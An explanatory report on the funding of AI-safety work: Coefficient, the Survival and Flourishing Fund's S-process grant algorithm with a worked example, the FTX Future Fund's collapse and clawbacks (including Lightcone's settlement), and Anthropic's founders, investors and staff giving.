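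The last common reply is that the AI industry spends far more on lobbying, but this depends on what one compares. In 2024, Meta reported about $24 million of federal lobbying on all subjects and OpenAI reported under $2 million, while Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety. The industry has since begun funding election campaigns as well. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. Coefficient committed more than three times that amount in 2025 and expects to commit about ten times that amount in 2026.

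Most of Coefficient's money pays for things like salaries and computing power, so comparing all of it with a lobbying budget is unfair. Leading the Future can also back candidates, which charities can't. A fair comparison would use only what Coefficient spends on influencing policy, but its AI totals don't list that separately. If it were 2% of the 2025 figure, it would be $7 million, well below Meta's lobbying. If it were 10%, it would be $35 million, and the defence would fail in a comparison with any single company. Testing the defence would require getting the actual figure from Coefficient.

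The companies' greater advantage is their wealth. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $130 billion on paper, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. That is more than six times Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune. If the bulletin's forecast is right, the foundation will be the third-largest funder of AI safety in 2026, behind Coefficient and Longview. Researchers who have worried for years about depending on one couple may soon have other donors to choose from, but one of the richest will have most of its money in OpenAI, the company they are supposed to scrutinize.

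## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the smaller funds

Projects that Coefficient won't support often apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn to fund. In 2025 it recommended $34.3 million in grants, about a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. The fund recruited twelve evaluators for the 2025 round rather than relying on a large staff of grantmakers, and used an algorithm to combine their opinions into a single allocation.

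### Tallinn's money and his reasons

Tallinn was born in 1972 in the Estonian capital, which shares his name. He helped create the file-sharing program Kazaa and was then a founding engineer of Skype, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). He also did well from buying cryptocurrency early, and his investment company, Metaplanet, was an early backer of DeepMind and Anthropic, as Shapira (2026) recounts in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

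In 2009 Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and arranged to meet him. Tallinn came to believe that AI might kill everyone, and he helped found the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk. He writes on his website that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk", so his argument does not depend on caring about distant generations.

Tallinn publishes a list of what he wants to fund. According to Shapira, who was an evaluator in 2026, Tallinn divides work on AI extinction risk into restrictive and constructive efforts. Restrictive efforts would slow or limit AI, for example through speed limits on training or a global off switch. Constructive efforts assume that advanced AI may arrive anyway. They include making people more intelligent, building chips that can shut themselves down, and giving an uncontrollable AI a morality that might lead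 it to treat people well.

The fund has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, Estonian World reports. The yearly total rose from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024, according to a copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki. Some of this money came from donors other than Tallinn, including the Future of Life Institute in late 2023. The fund recommends grants and the donors pay them, so a recommended project may get nothing if the payment is too difficult to arrange.

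### The S-process, step by step

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, helped develop it.

An applicant fills in a long form, which also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a smaller, faster payment that can be approved before the main round by a single "speculator". Speculators are trusted people chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. An application needs a speculation grant to be sure of reaching the evaluators, and over 95% of those evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the evaluators later recommend less than the applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the larger amount. In 2025, for example, the evaluators recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which had already received $433,911.

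The evaluators work in three groups, called tracks. The six on the Main Track consider anything that might help humanity survive and flourish. The three on the Freedom Track look especially for ways to stop AI from concentrating power, and the three on the Fairness Track look especially for ways AI could help people who have little power. All the evaluators see the same applications, and they often support projects outside their own track's subject.

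Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant to show how much good another dollar would do. The curve usually starts high, because the first $100,000 may keep a project going, and falls as the most urgent needs are met. The evaluators then read one another's notes, argue, and revise their curves. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws a similar curve for each evaluator to show how much he values letting that evaluator direct another dollar.

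The algorithm then gives the evaluators turns. On each turn, an evaluator's next slice of money goes to the applicant with the highest

v(x),

where x is the amount that applicant has received so far from everyone, and v(x) is the value the evaluator puts on the next slice. One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a project funded even if nobody else likes it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) marks two grants that other evaluators publicly opposed. One was $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, which at least two evaluators had disowned.

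In 2025 the fund also added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone else's. This evaluator directed $3.6 million, much of it to projects that many evaluators liked moderately. Tallinn can adjust the amounts and fund projects that the process rejected.

An evaluator who expects a colleague to fund a project could cheat by pretending to dislike it and saving her own share for something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator four times, thinks that honest answers work well enough and that serious cheating would be obvious to the other evaluators (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

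### An invented round

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have $900,000 to divide among a forum, a lab and a course, in steps of $100,000. The donor trusts them equally, so each gets three turns. This table shows how much each of them values an applicant's first $100,000:

| Evaluator | Forum | Lab | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 7 | 9 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each value falls by 1 for every $100,000 the applicant has already received, whoever gave it.

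Ana goes first and funds the forum. Ben now values the forum's next $100,000 at 8, still more than the lab's 7, so he funds the forum too. Chloe funds the course. On her second turn, Ana gives the forum another $100,000, which lowers Ben's value for the next $100,000 to 6, so he switches to the lab. The last round goes the same way as the second, and the forum ends with $400,000, the lab with $200,000 and the course with $300,000.

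Now suppose Ana is married to the forum's director and has to recuse herself from decisions about it. She still has $300,000, and all of it goes to the lab. Ben sees that the forum has less money than before, so he gives it all three of his turns. The forum gets $300,000, which is $100,000 less than in the first round.

If Ben is also a friend of the director and withdraws, the forum gets nothing:

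| Who can fund the forum | Forum | Lab | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | $400,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Ben and Chloe | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Chloe | $0 | $600,000 | $300,000 |

Nobody's opinion of the forum has changed, but Ana and Ben, who liked it, now have to spend their money on its competitors, and Chloe never liked it much. An applicant with many friends among the evaluators can therefore do worse than an equally good one whose supporters have no personal ties to it. The rule still guards against bias, since Ana and Ben may have rated the forum highly out of friendship. But they may also know it best, and recusal excludes that knowledge too.

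### Recusal in the real rounds

Lightcone has told its donors that about half the evaluators usually have to recuse themselves from evaluating it. This is less severe than in the example because a real round has a dozen evaluators. Lightcone still received the fifth-largest recommendation in 2025.

The 2025 announcement does not list recusals, but it shows how much each track recommended. MIRI's Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares were two of the six Main Track evaluators. That track recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, while the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000. Mowshowitz, who has close ties to Lightcone, was one of the three Freedom Track evaluators. That track recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, while the Main Track recommended $1,245,000.

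Recusal could explain much of both results, but so could the order in which the money arrived. In the first invented round, Ben stopped funding the forum because Ana had already funded it. Similarly, the other four Main Track evaluators may have liked MIRI but seen that it was already getting plenty from the Freedom Track. Someone with all the evaluators' curves could rerun the round to find out. The fund lets evaluators publish their own curves, provided they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous.

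### Who got the money

These were the six largest recommendations in 2025:

| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
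| Lightcone | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |

The last row does not quite add up because of rounding. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, the AI Policy Institute polls the public and works on policy, and Palisade studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. SecureDNA helps companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, so not all of the fund's money goes to AI safety.

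The list has almost 90 entries, many of them under $200,000. Besides its own grant, Lightcone was due to receive about $1.2 million as fiscal sponsor for four smaller projects, including AI Lab Watch and John Wentworth's research.

The fund had expected to recommend $10–20 million but recommended far more. The Freedom Track's three evaluators had an expected budget of $2–4 million but directed $14 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. The Fairness Track's evaluators directed $1.8 million, slightly less than planned. Tallinn's opinion of the evaluators helped decide how much each of them could direct.

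For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. Its three usual tracks would receive a total of $14–28 million, and new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement would receive $2–4 million each. Self-enhancement includes raising human intelligence, which the fund hopes will help people keep pace with AI.

Tallinn also supports work outside these rounds. According to the listings site Granted AI, an Initiative Committee of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters makes grants without waiting for applications. The fund has also offered a prize of $5–20 million for helping AI labs inspect one another, Mowshowitz notes in *AI #189*.

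### Matching pledges

About $9.7 million of the money recommended in 2025 was in what the fund calls matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipients raise money elsewhere. An applicant chooses how much of its funding to take this way, a deadline and a matching rate from 0.25 to 4. Tallinn then pays that many dollars for each dollar of outside donations, up to the limit of the pledge. To collect $100,000, an organisation needs $25,000 from other donors at a rate of 4, or $400,000 at a rate of 0.25.

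FAR.AI chose a rate of 0.25 and had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3, so it needed to raise only $90,000 to collect $270,000. The algorithm gave applicants extra credit for the outside money a pledge would require, so FAR.AI may have won a larger pledge by agreeing to a harder condition.

The fund lists MIRI's pledge as $1,392,000, but MIRI advertised $1.6 million to donors. The difference nearly equals MIRI's $215,000 speculation grant, which was presumably subject to the same condition. Lightcone's pledge was up to $500,000 at a rate of 0.25, before the deduction for Tallinn's settlement advance.

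The fund hopes that matching will encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on Tallinn. Matching gives organisations a reason to run public appeals like MIRI's, though it is unclear how much of the money raised would have come in without a match. A match also does not necessarily increase Tallinn's total giving, since he can spend any unclaimed money on other projects. A donor who claims it for MIRI may be taking it from one of those projects, which is good only if MIRI would use it better.

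### Three smaller funds

A researcher who needs a few months' salary can apply to a smaller fund, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective altruists set it up in 2017, and it has given away several million dollars in a typical year, mostly in grants of tens of thousands of dollars. One of its part-time managers investigates each application, several score it, and the fund pays if the average score is high enough. It aims to decide within weeks, but some applicants have waited months. In 2019 it made a much-criticised grant of $28,000 to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to winners of mathematics olympiads.

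The managers often know applicants personally and are supposed to withdraw from decisions about people close to them. The fund also had a more general conflict of interest, because for some years its chair worked at Open Philanthropy, one of its largest donors. She stepped down in 2023, when the two organisations tried to become more independent of each other.

Managers from the Long-Term Future Fund also started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund for donors who want to support only AI safety. It makes the same kind of small grants at a similar speed. Many of the same people evaluate applications to both funds, so an applicant rejected by one has little reason to expect a different answer from the other. Habryka has worked on both.

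Manifund's regranting programme is usually the fastest of the three. The programme had roughly $2 million to distribute in 2025, and its regrantors often have budgets of $100,000 or more. A regrantor can approve a grant alone, and the money may arrive within a week or two, after Manifund makes basic legal checks. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, have both been regrantors, and either could easily receive a proposal from a former student or colleague. Manifund publishes most grants with the regrantor's reasons, so other people can at least spot a conflict of interest and ask about it.

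### Many evaluators or one large staff

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round. In 2026 they had roughly 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, which would allow about nine minutes for each. They had to form opinions on only 50, but that would still allow only about 36 minutes each, even if they spent no time in meetings.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by a Main Track evaluator whom commenters call Zach, says that the required tasks alone took much more than 30 hours. He believes he read no application in full, and he complained that the software sometimes deleted his changes. Some evaluators did not understand the curves they were drawing. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until Zach objected. The matching pledges were even more confusing because the fund explained the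 details only at the end.

Ethan, who runs the company that operates the fund, replied that evaluators did divide up the detailed work. His logs showed one of Zach's notes reverting to an earlier version and three others losing text. He also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait for the main round. But Zach estimates that the fund takes about five months after the application deadline to decide on everything else. Nobody at the fund is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, as a grantmaker at Coefficient could.

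Another 2026 evaluator endorsed Zach's complaints. Mowshowitz also considered them valid, though he still viewed the fund positively overall. He had written in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even after working well beyond the required hours. Zach himself guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

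Having many evaluators matters most for projects that people disagree about. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic about a project that is actually harmful. If twelve of them judge independently, and one enthusiast is enough to fund it, the chance that it gets money is

1 − 0.9^12 = 72%.

At Coefficient, only two people have to agree on a typical grant. If each had the same 10% chance of wrongly approving the harmful project, they would fund it only 1% of the time. But if the project were good and unusual, and each person had a 30% chance of seeing its merit, the twelve evaluators would fund it almost 99% of the time and the pair at Coefficient 9% of the time. Which system is better depends on whether strange proposals are more often harmful or merely unpopular.

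The real evaluators are less independent than this. They discuss applications before the algorithm runs, and the fund often invites the same people back. Scott Alexander served in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* says he was due to serve again in 2026. Many evaluators also know one another from the same blogs and organisations, so they may all miss the same thing. Tallinn can correct a mistake at the end, but every grant then depends on one donor's judgement, much as Coefficient's grants depend on the judgement of Moskovitz and Tuna.

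Even so, the fund has supported work that Good Ventures stopped paying for, including Lightcone's. Zach would like it to do more of this. If it pays for a project that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded in full, it mostly saves Good Ventures money, while a project that Good Ventures refuses may have no other funder. But he thinks evaluators don't consider this enough because the software doesn't make it obvious. He also says that the fund has tried to limit its spending on advocacy, which could make it a less dependable funder for groups that campaign against AI development.

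Lightcone Commons uses the S-process with many donors instead of one. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka invited anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year to take part and predicted about $20 million of grants in the first round. Donors who support the same project pay in proportion to their giving in that round. For a project that needs $300,000, a donor giving $2 million would pay $200,000 and a donor giving $1 million would pay $100,000. This gives donors less reason to hold back and hope that somebody else will pay.

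Evaluators can also ignore subjects they know little about, which should help with the shortage of time. At the platform's 2% fee, an evaluator trusted with $5 million would make $100,000. That is enough to attract people who could not otherwise spare the time, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already want to fund. Lightcone Commons lets donors read records of the evaluators' arguments, which may help them notice if this happens.

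## The FTX Future Fund: a year of grants and the creditors' claims

For most of 2022, AI-safety projects could also apply to the FTX Future Fund, which moved faster than any of these funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied most of the money. FTX went bankrupt that November, Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, and the company's lawyers asked charities to return gifts that many had already spent.

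### Bankman-Fried and effective altruism

Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, in 2012 while studying physics at MIT. MacAskill was encouraging students to consider "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried became a trader, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, and then started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with staff and loans largely from the movement. He opened FTX in 2019. The Standard reports that he said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and that MacAskill put him in touch with Elon Musk.

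The Future Fund opened in February 2022. Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reported that the fund might give away as much as $1 billion that year. Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, ran it with a handful of staff, and MacAskill advised them.

### Over a million dollars a day

The fund passed its minimum target within four months. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, or more than $1 million a day:

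| How the fund found the project | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 25 | $73M |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M |
| Open call, with over 1,700 applications | 69 | $26M |

The amounts fall slightly short of the total because of rounding. AI accounted for only $20 million, though some of the $34 million for effective altruism went to the same community. By September the fund's website listed about $160 million in commitments.

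The staff were most excited about regranting, in which they gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and usually approved their recommendations within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a Berkeley law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund agreed within a day, in time for him to turn down a law firm. Beckstead and his colleagues thought they would have missed most of the regranted projects without the regrantors, although more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

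The fund paid regrantors based on the quality and quantity of their grants, and did not publish their names. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, it promised to check each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity law. These checks could catch bad projects, but they did not protect good ones from problems with the donor.

### The collapse

In early November 2022, a leaked balance sheet showed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that FTX did not have it, because Alameda had been using their deposits. About $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

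The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for their grants (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). They were "devastated" that many promised grants would probably go unpaid (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Some recipients had already hired staff or left jobs. Open Philanthropy invited recipients to apply to it for funding instead, which made the field still more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

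A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March. He appealed, and the appeals court heard his case in November 2025.

### How a clawback works

A clawback is a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. Suppose a company owes its customers $10 million and has $6 million left, enough to pay them 60 cents on the dollar. If it gives $2 million to charity and then goes bankrupt, the customers get only 40 cents. Recovering the gift would bring that back to 60 cents.

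Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, an estate can recover a payment from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company intended to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than fair value in return, whatever its intent. A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that they gave the company something of value for it. An honest landlord who charged FTX a normal rent is therefore fairly safe. An honest charity is more exposed because it gave FTX nothing that creditors could use, and it can still owe the money after spending it on good work.

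Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, after trustees had tried to recover bankrupt people's gifts to their churches. The law protects an individual's gifts of up to 15% of a year's income, and sometimes larger gifts if the person regularly gave that much. It does not cover gifts from companies, or gifts made with intent to defraud creditors.

Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" here, and says that judges who felt obliged to rule against charities have called for it to change. A commenter on his account replied that the charity has at least been able to do some of its work with the money, while the customers got nothing. Exempting gifts from creditors' claims soon after they are made would also tempt the owners of a failing company to give everything to causes they liked.

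Cryptocurrency prices later rose, the estate sold investments including a stake in Anthropic, and in October 2024 a judge approved a plan to repay nearly all creditors in full, with interest. If FTX had been solvent all along, the estate could not have recovered gifts by arguing that FTX was insolvent, though it could still have argued that they were part of a fraud. But "in full" meant the value of customers' accounts in November 2022. Someone who had held one bitcoin was owed about $17,000, although a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 when the judge approved the plan.

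### What other charities paid

FTX and its related companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate's lawyers started with the largest and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing. By the time of the *FTX Examiner Report*, they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, an average of about $1.4 million each. They sued others, and *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit* (Wittenberg, 2024) reports a $16 million settlement in one such case.

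BERI, a Berkeley charity that supports research on existential risk, returned everything it had received from FTX. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate as much as its British and American branches had received in 2022. Its American branch had passed some of that money on to others. A commenter on Habryka's *Quick takes* wrote that, according to the settlement papers, suing many of these smaller recipients would cost more than it recovered, and they might have extra defences.

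Some grantees wanted to return money even though nobody had asked for it back. One wrote in the blog post *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that she had offered her unspent grant to the estate and got no reply, so she planned to give it to Feeding America, a hunger charity that did not benefit her or her field. She thought that anyone who could afford to give up unspent FTX money had a strong duty to do so, but that this duty did not cover money already spent on salaries, taxes or moving costs.

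### Lightcone's case

Lightcone received about $4 million in FTX grants between March and October 2022. It spent most of this on its shared office, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. FTX had also placed a $1 million deposit with an escrow company for Lightcone's purchase of a property. The purchase went through on 4 November, a week before the bankruptcy. The escrow company then tried to return the deposit to FTX but could not reach anyone.

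Habryka says Lightcone could not simply repay the grants, because it had spent or committed nearly all the money and was in debt until the autumn of 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, and it refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover existing bills.

He also left some of the estate's letters unanswered for months while he looked for a lawyer. Nearly every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait, since the estate might not yet be able to settle and could use anything he said against him. He now thinks that advice was mistaken.

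Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 it had in assets and cash. A commenter pointed out that this was 17.5 cents for each dollar of grants. The estate rejected the offer without naming its own figure, and on 13 May 2024 it sued to recover about $5 million, including the deposit. *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (PacerMonitor, 2024), the court docket, lists CFAR as a defendant because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor and had legally received the grants. The estate also sued a new corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, which according to Habryka had never done anything and had $50 in the bank.

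They settled later that year for $1.7 million, about 43% of the grants. Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the fundraising appeal that followed, puts legal fees at another 15% of the FTX money, or about $600,000 if the total was $4 million. The settlement was well over twice the rejected offer, so the estate gained by suing unless its own lawyers cost more than the extra $1 million.

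Lightcone repaid a smaller share of what it had received than BERI or Effective Ventures did. A likely reason is that it had little cash. The estate could have won a judgment for the full amount and then spent years trying to collect it from an organisation whose main asset was a mortgaged hotel. Clawbacks are slightly perverse in this respect, because a charity that has kept careful reserves may repay more than one that has spent everything.

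### Repaying the advance

Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the fund's parent organisation, supplied the $1.7 million as an advance on future grants. Whenever the fund recommends money for Lightcone, Tallinn expects to pay half and withhold the other half, until he has withheld $1.29 million. He thought it fairer to recover this lower amount than the full $1.7 million, so $410,000 of the advance was in effect a gift.

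Recovering $1.29 million this way takes $2.58 million of recommendations. The same arrangement cut the match that Lightcone Infrastructure could offer donors in December 2025 from 25% to 12.5%. For every $100,000 from other donors, Tallinn would pay Lightcone $12,500 and keep $12,500 towards the advance. Outside donors therefore helped pay off the settlement as well as support new work.

If Lightcone had raised the full $2.6 million that qualified for matching, the withheld half would have been $325,000, nearly enough to finish repaying the advance. Based on the donations Lightcone had reported by June 2026, Tallinn could have withheld at most about $182,000, so some of the advance is probably still outstanding unless other grants have covered the rest. Tallinn also took a risk, because he can withhold money only if the fund's evaluators keep recommending grants to Lightcone.

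Losing FTX and then Open Philanthropy as funders also forced Lightcone to shrink. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million.

### What the leaders had heard

In 2018, about half of Alameda's staff left after a dispute with Bankman-Fried. Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* in March 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, that he was dishonest and managed the firm recklessly. MacAskill and Beckstead later helped give away Bankman-Fried's money.

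Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early employees, made a similar complaint on Twitter just after the collapse. In the comments on the resignation letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, he clarified that he was not accusing the movement's leaders or the fund's staff of knowing about fraud at FTX. The former employees who spoke to *TIME* had left before FTX existed and had not foreseen the fraud.

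Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and reported in December 2023 that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. That finding covers Beckstead and MacAskill, who had both been trustees. But Effective Ventures published only a summary, and whether the two knew of a crime was an easier question than why the earlier complaints had not made them more cautious about tying the movement's reputation to one man. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's American board over its handling of FTX, publicly called for a wider investigation in 2024, but none followed.

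Britain's Charity Commission also held an inquiry and closed it without finding misconduct by the British trustees.

### Changes made and changes refused

The clearest changes were at Effective Ventures. Beckstead and MacAskill left its boards, and it said it had tightened its donor checks and conflict-of-interest rules. It also decided to split up, so that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become independent organisations with their own boards. A lawsuit against one project would then be less likely to endanger the rest. A small group led by Julia Wise, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, collected advice on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing, but could not make other organisations follow it.

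Better donor checks might not have exposed the fraud. Large investment firms examined FTX before investing hundreds of millions of dollars and missed it. A charity that asked Alameda's former employees would have learned something the accounts didn't show, but acting on it would have meant turning down a large gift because of an old quarrel at another company.

Reserves still vary widely. MIRI aims to keep two years' spending in the bank, while Lightcone had less than a month's at the end of 2025. The surest protection would be to leave a gift unspent until the two-year period has passed, but few charities could afford that. Lightcone would have had to leave $4 million idle and raise another $4 million to do the same work.

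Some reformers wanted to limit donors' power. In January 2023 an anonymous group of effective altruists proposed in *Doing EA Better* that the community should make funding decisions collectively within five years. The big donors did not agree, and Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn still decide what to do with their own money.

Congress has not changed the law either. Habryka would extend the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter who had defended clawbacks replied that this would not have saved Lightcone, because the protection does not apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. Congress would also have to decide how much a company could safely give, and a limit that suited a grocery chain with thin profits might make no sense for a technology firm. He suggested that strong protection for large gifts might depend on the company having passed a thorough audit.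 But FTX had auditors, and the executive who took over after the bankruptcy seriously doubted the accounts they had approved.

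## Anthropic: founders, investors and staff giving

In 2022 Bankman-Fried's company FTX and its sister firm Alameda paid $500 million for shares in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. That was three times as much as the Future Fund committed to all its projects. Unlike Lightcone, Anthropic did not have to return the money when FTX failed, because it had given shares in exchange.

Anthropic came partly out of the same circles as the Berkeley charities. Several of its founders knew the main funders of AI safety, some of whom were among its first investors. It went public in November 2026. Its founders and staff have promised to give away so much of their stock that many AI-safety groups may come to depend on their donations.

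### Seven people from OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela oversaw its safety and policy work. They founded Anthropic with Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, all of whom had worked at OpenAI or with it. *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, a hostile essay by d'Ancona (2026), dates their departure to December 2020. Anthropic opened in early 2021.

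OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft. Members of the group that left had helped build GPT-3, a language model whose abilities came largely from its size. They expected even larger models to do much more, and wanted a company that would give safety more weight. Dario has since said he saw little point in arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted.

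Some of Anthropic's founders had thought about charity long before they had any money. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* retells Kaplan's story of how he and Dario, then both doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which causes could do the most good. Dario was also an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income. Ord and MacAskill started the group that runs the pledge.

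Dario Amodei's former housemate Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Olah had spoken at the Singularity Summit. Clark, by contrast, reported on technology for Bloomberg before he joined OpenAI.

### The first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round and $580 million in its second:

| Investor | Investment | What became of the stake |
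|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the first round, May 2021; his own share is not public | Not public |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Joined the first round; amount not public | Moved to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 |
| FTX and Alameda | $500M of the second round, April 2022 | The estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

Bankman-Fried's companies supplied about 71% of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Dario Amodei later said he had noticed enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting shares.

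Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the FTX stake at about 8% and the proceeds at $884 million, but that sum covers only the first of two main sales, and the second raised roughly another $450 million. An undiluted 8% would have been worth $120 billion when Anthropic listed. Every funding round since 2022 has diluted the early holdings, but even a tenth of that amount would be nine times what the FTX estate received. Customers were waiting for cash, so the estate could hardly have kept the stake for two more years.

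Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is more awkward because he also pays for campaigns to slow AI down. He has said that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that backing one also spread the technology.

KSL reported that a spokesperson for Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, told the *New York Times* that the couple had given up their stake to avoid profiting personally.

These early backers now matter much less as owners. Amazon holds close to 11% of Anthropic and Google's parent company nearly 10%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

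### What Anthropic denies

Both Amodeis say they do not belong to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo report that Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document that guides Claude's behaviour, has said effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Askell took the Giving What We Can pledge early on and was once married to MacAskill.

Some of the ties are institutional. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its board. The first five, in 2023, included Zach Robinson, who then ran the American branch of Effective Ventures; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy with Dario.

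Few of Anthropic's staff, by contrast, are known to have taken the 10% pledge. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites a *Financial Times* count of more than 60 current and former employees who have. That is only around 1% of the company's staff of about 5,300, even before excluding those who have left. Some people sympathise with effective altruism without taking the pledge, but the count makes it hard to describe Anthropic as a company of effective altruists.

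Askell's description may therefore fit the company most employees now join, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's beginnings well. People close to effective altruism helped found the company, governed it and supplied most of its early money. Anthropic also has had reasons to downplay these ties, first because of Bankman-Fried's fraud and now because Trump's allies are using the connection against Amodei.

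### What DeepMind and OpenAI owed to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's clearest contribution to DeepMind was introducing its founders to Peter Thiel in 2010. Shane Legg, one of the founders, already had a link to Yudkowsky's institute, whose Canadian sister organisation had given him a $10,000 prize for his research on machine superintelligence. The evidence for these contacts is strong because they are specific events that several people have described. It is less clear that DeepMind needed them, since its founders were talented and might have found another investor, though few people were funding such work in 2010.

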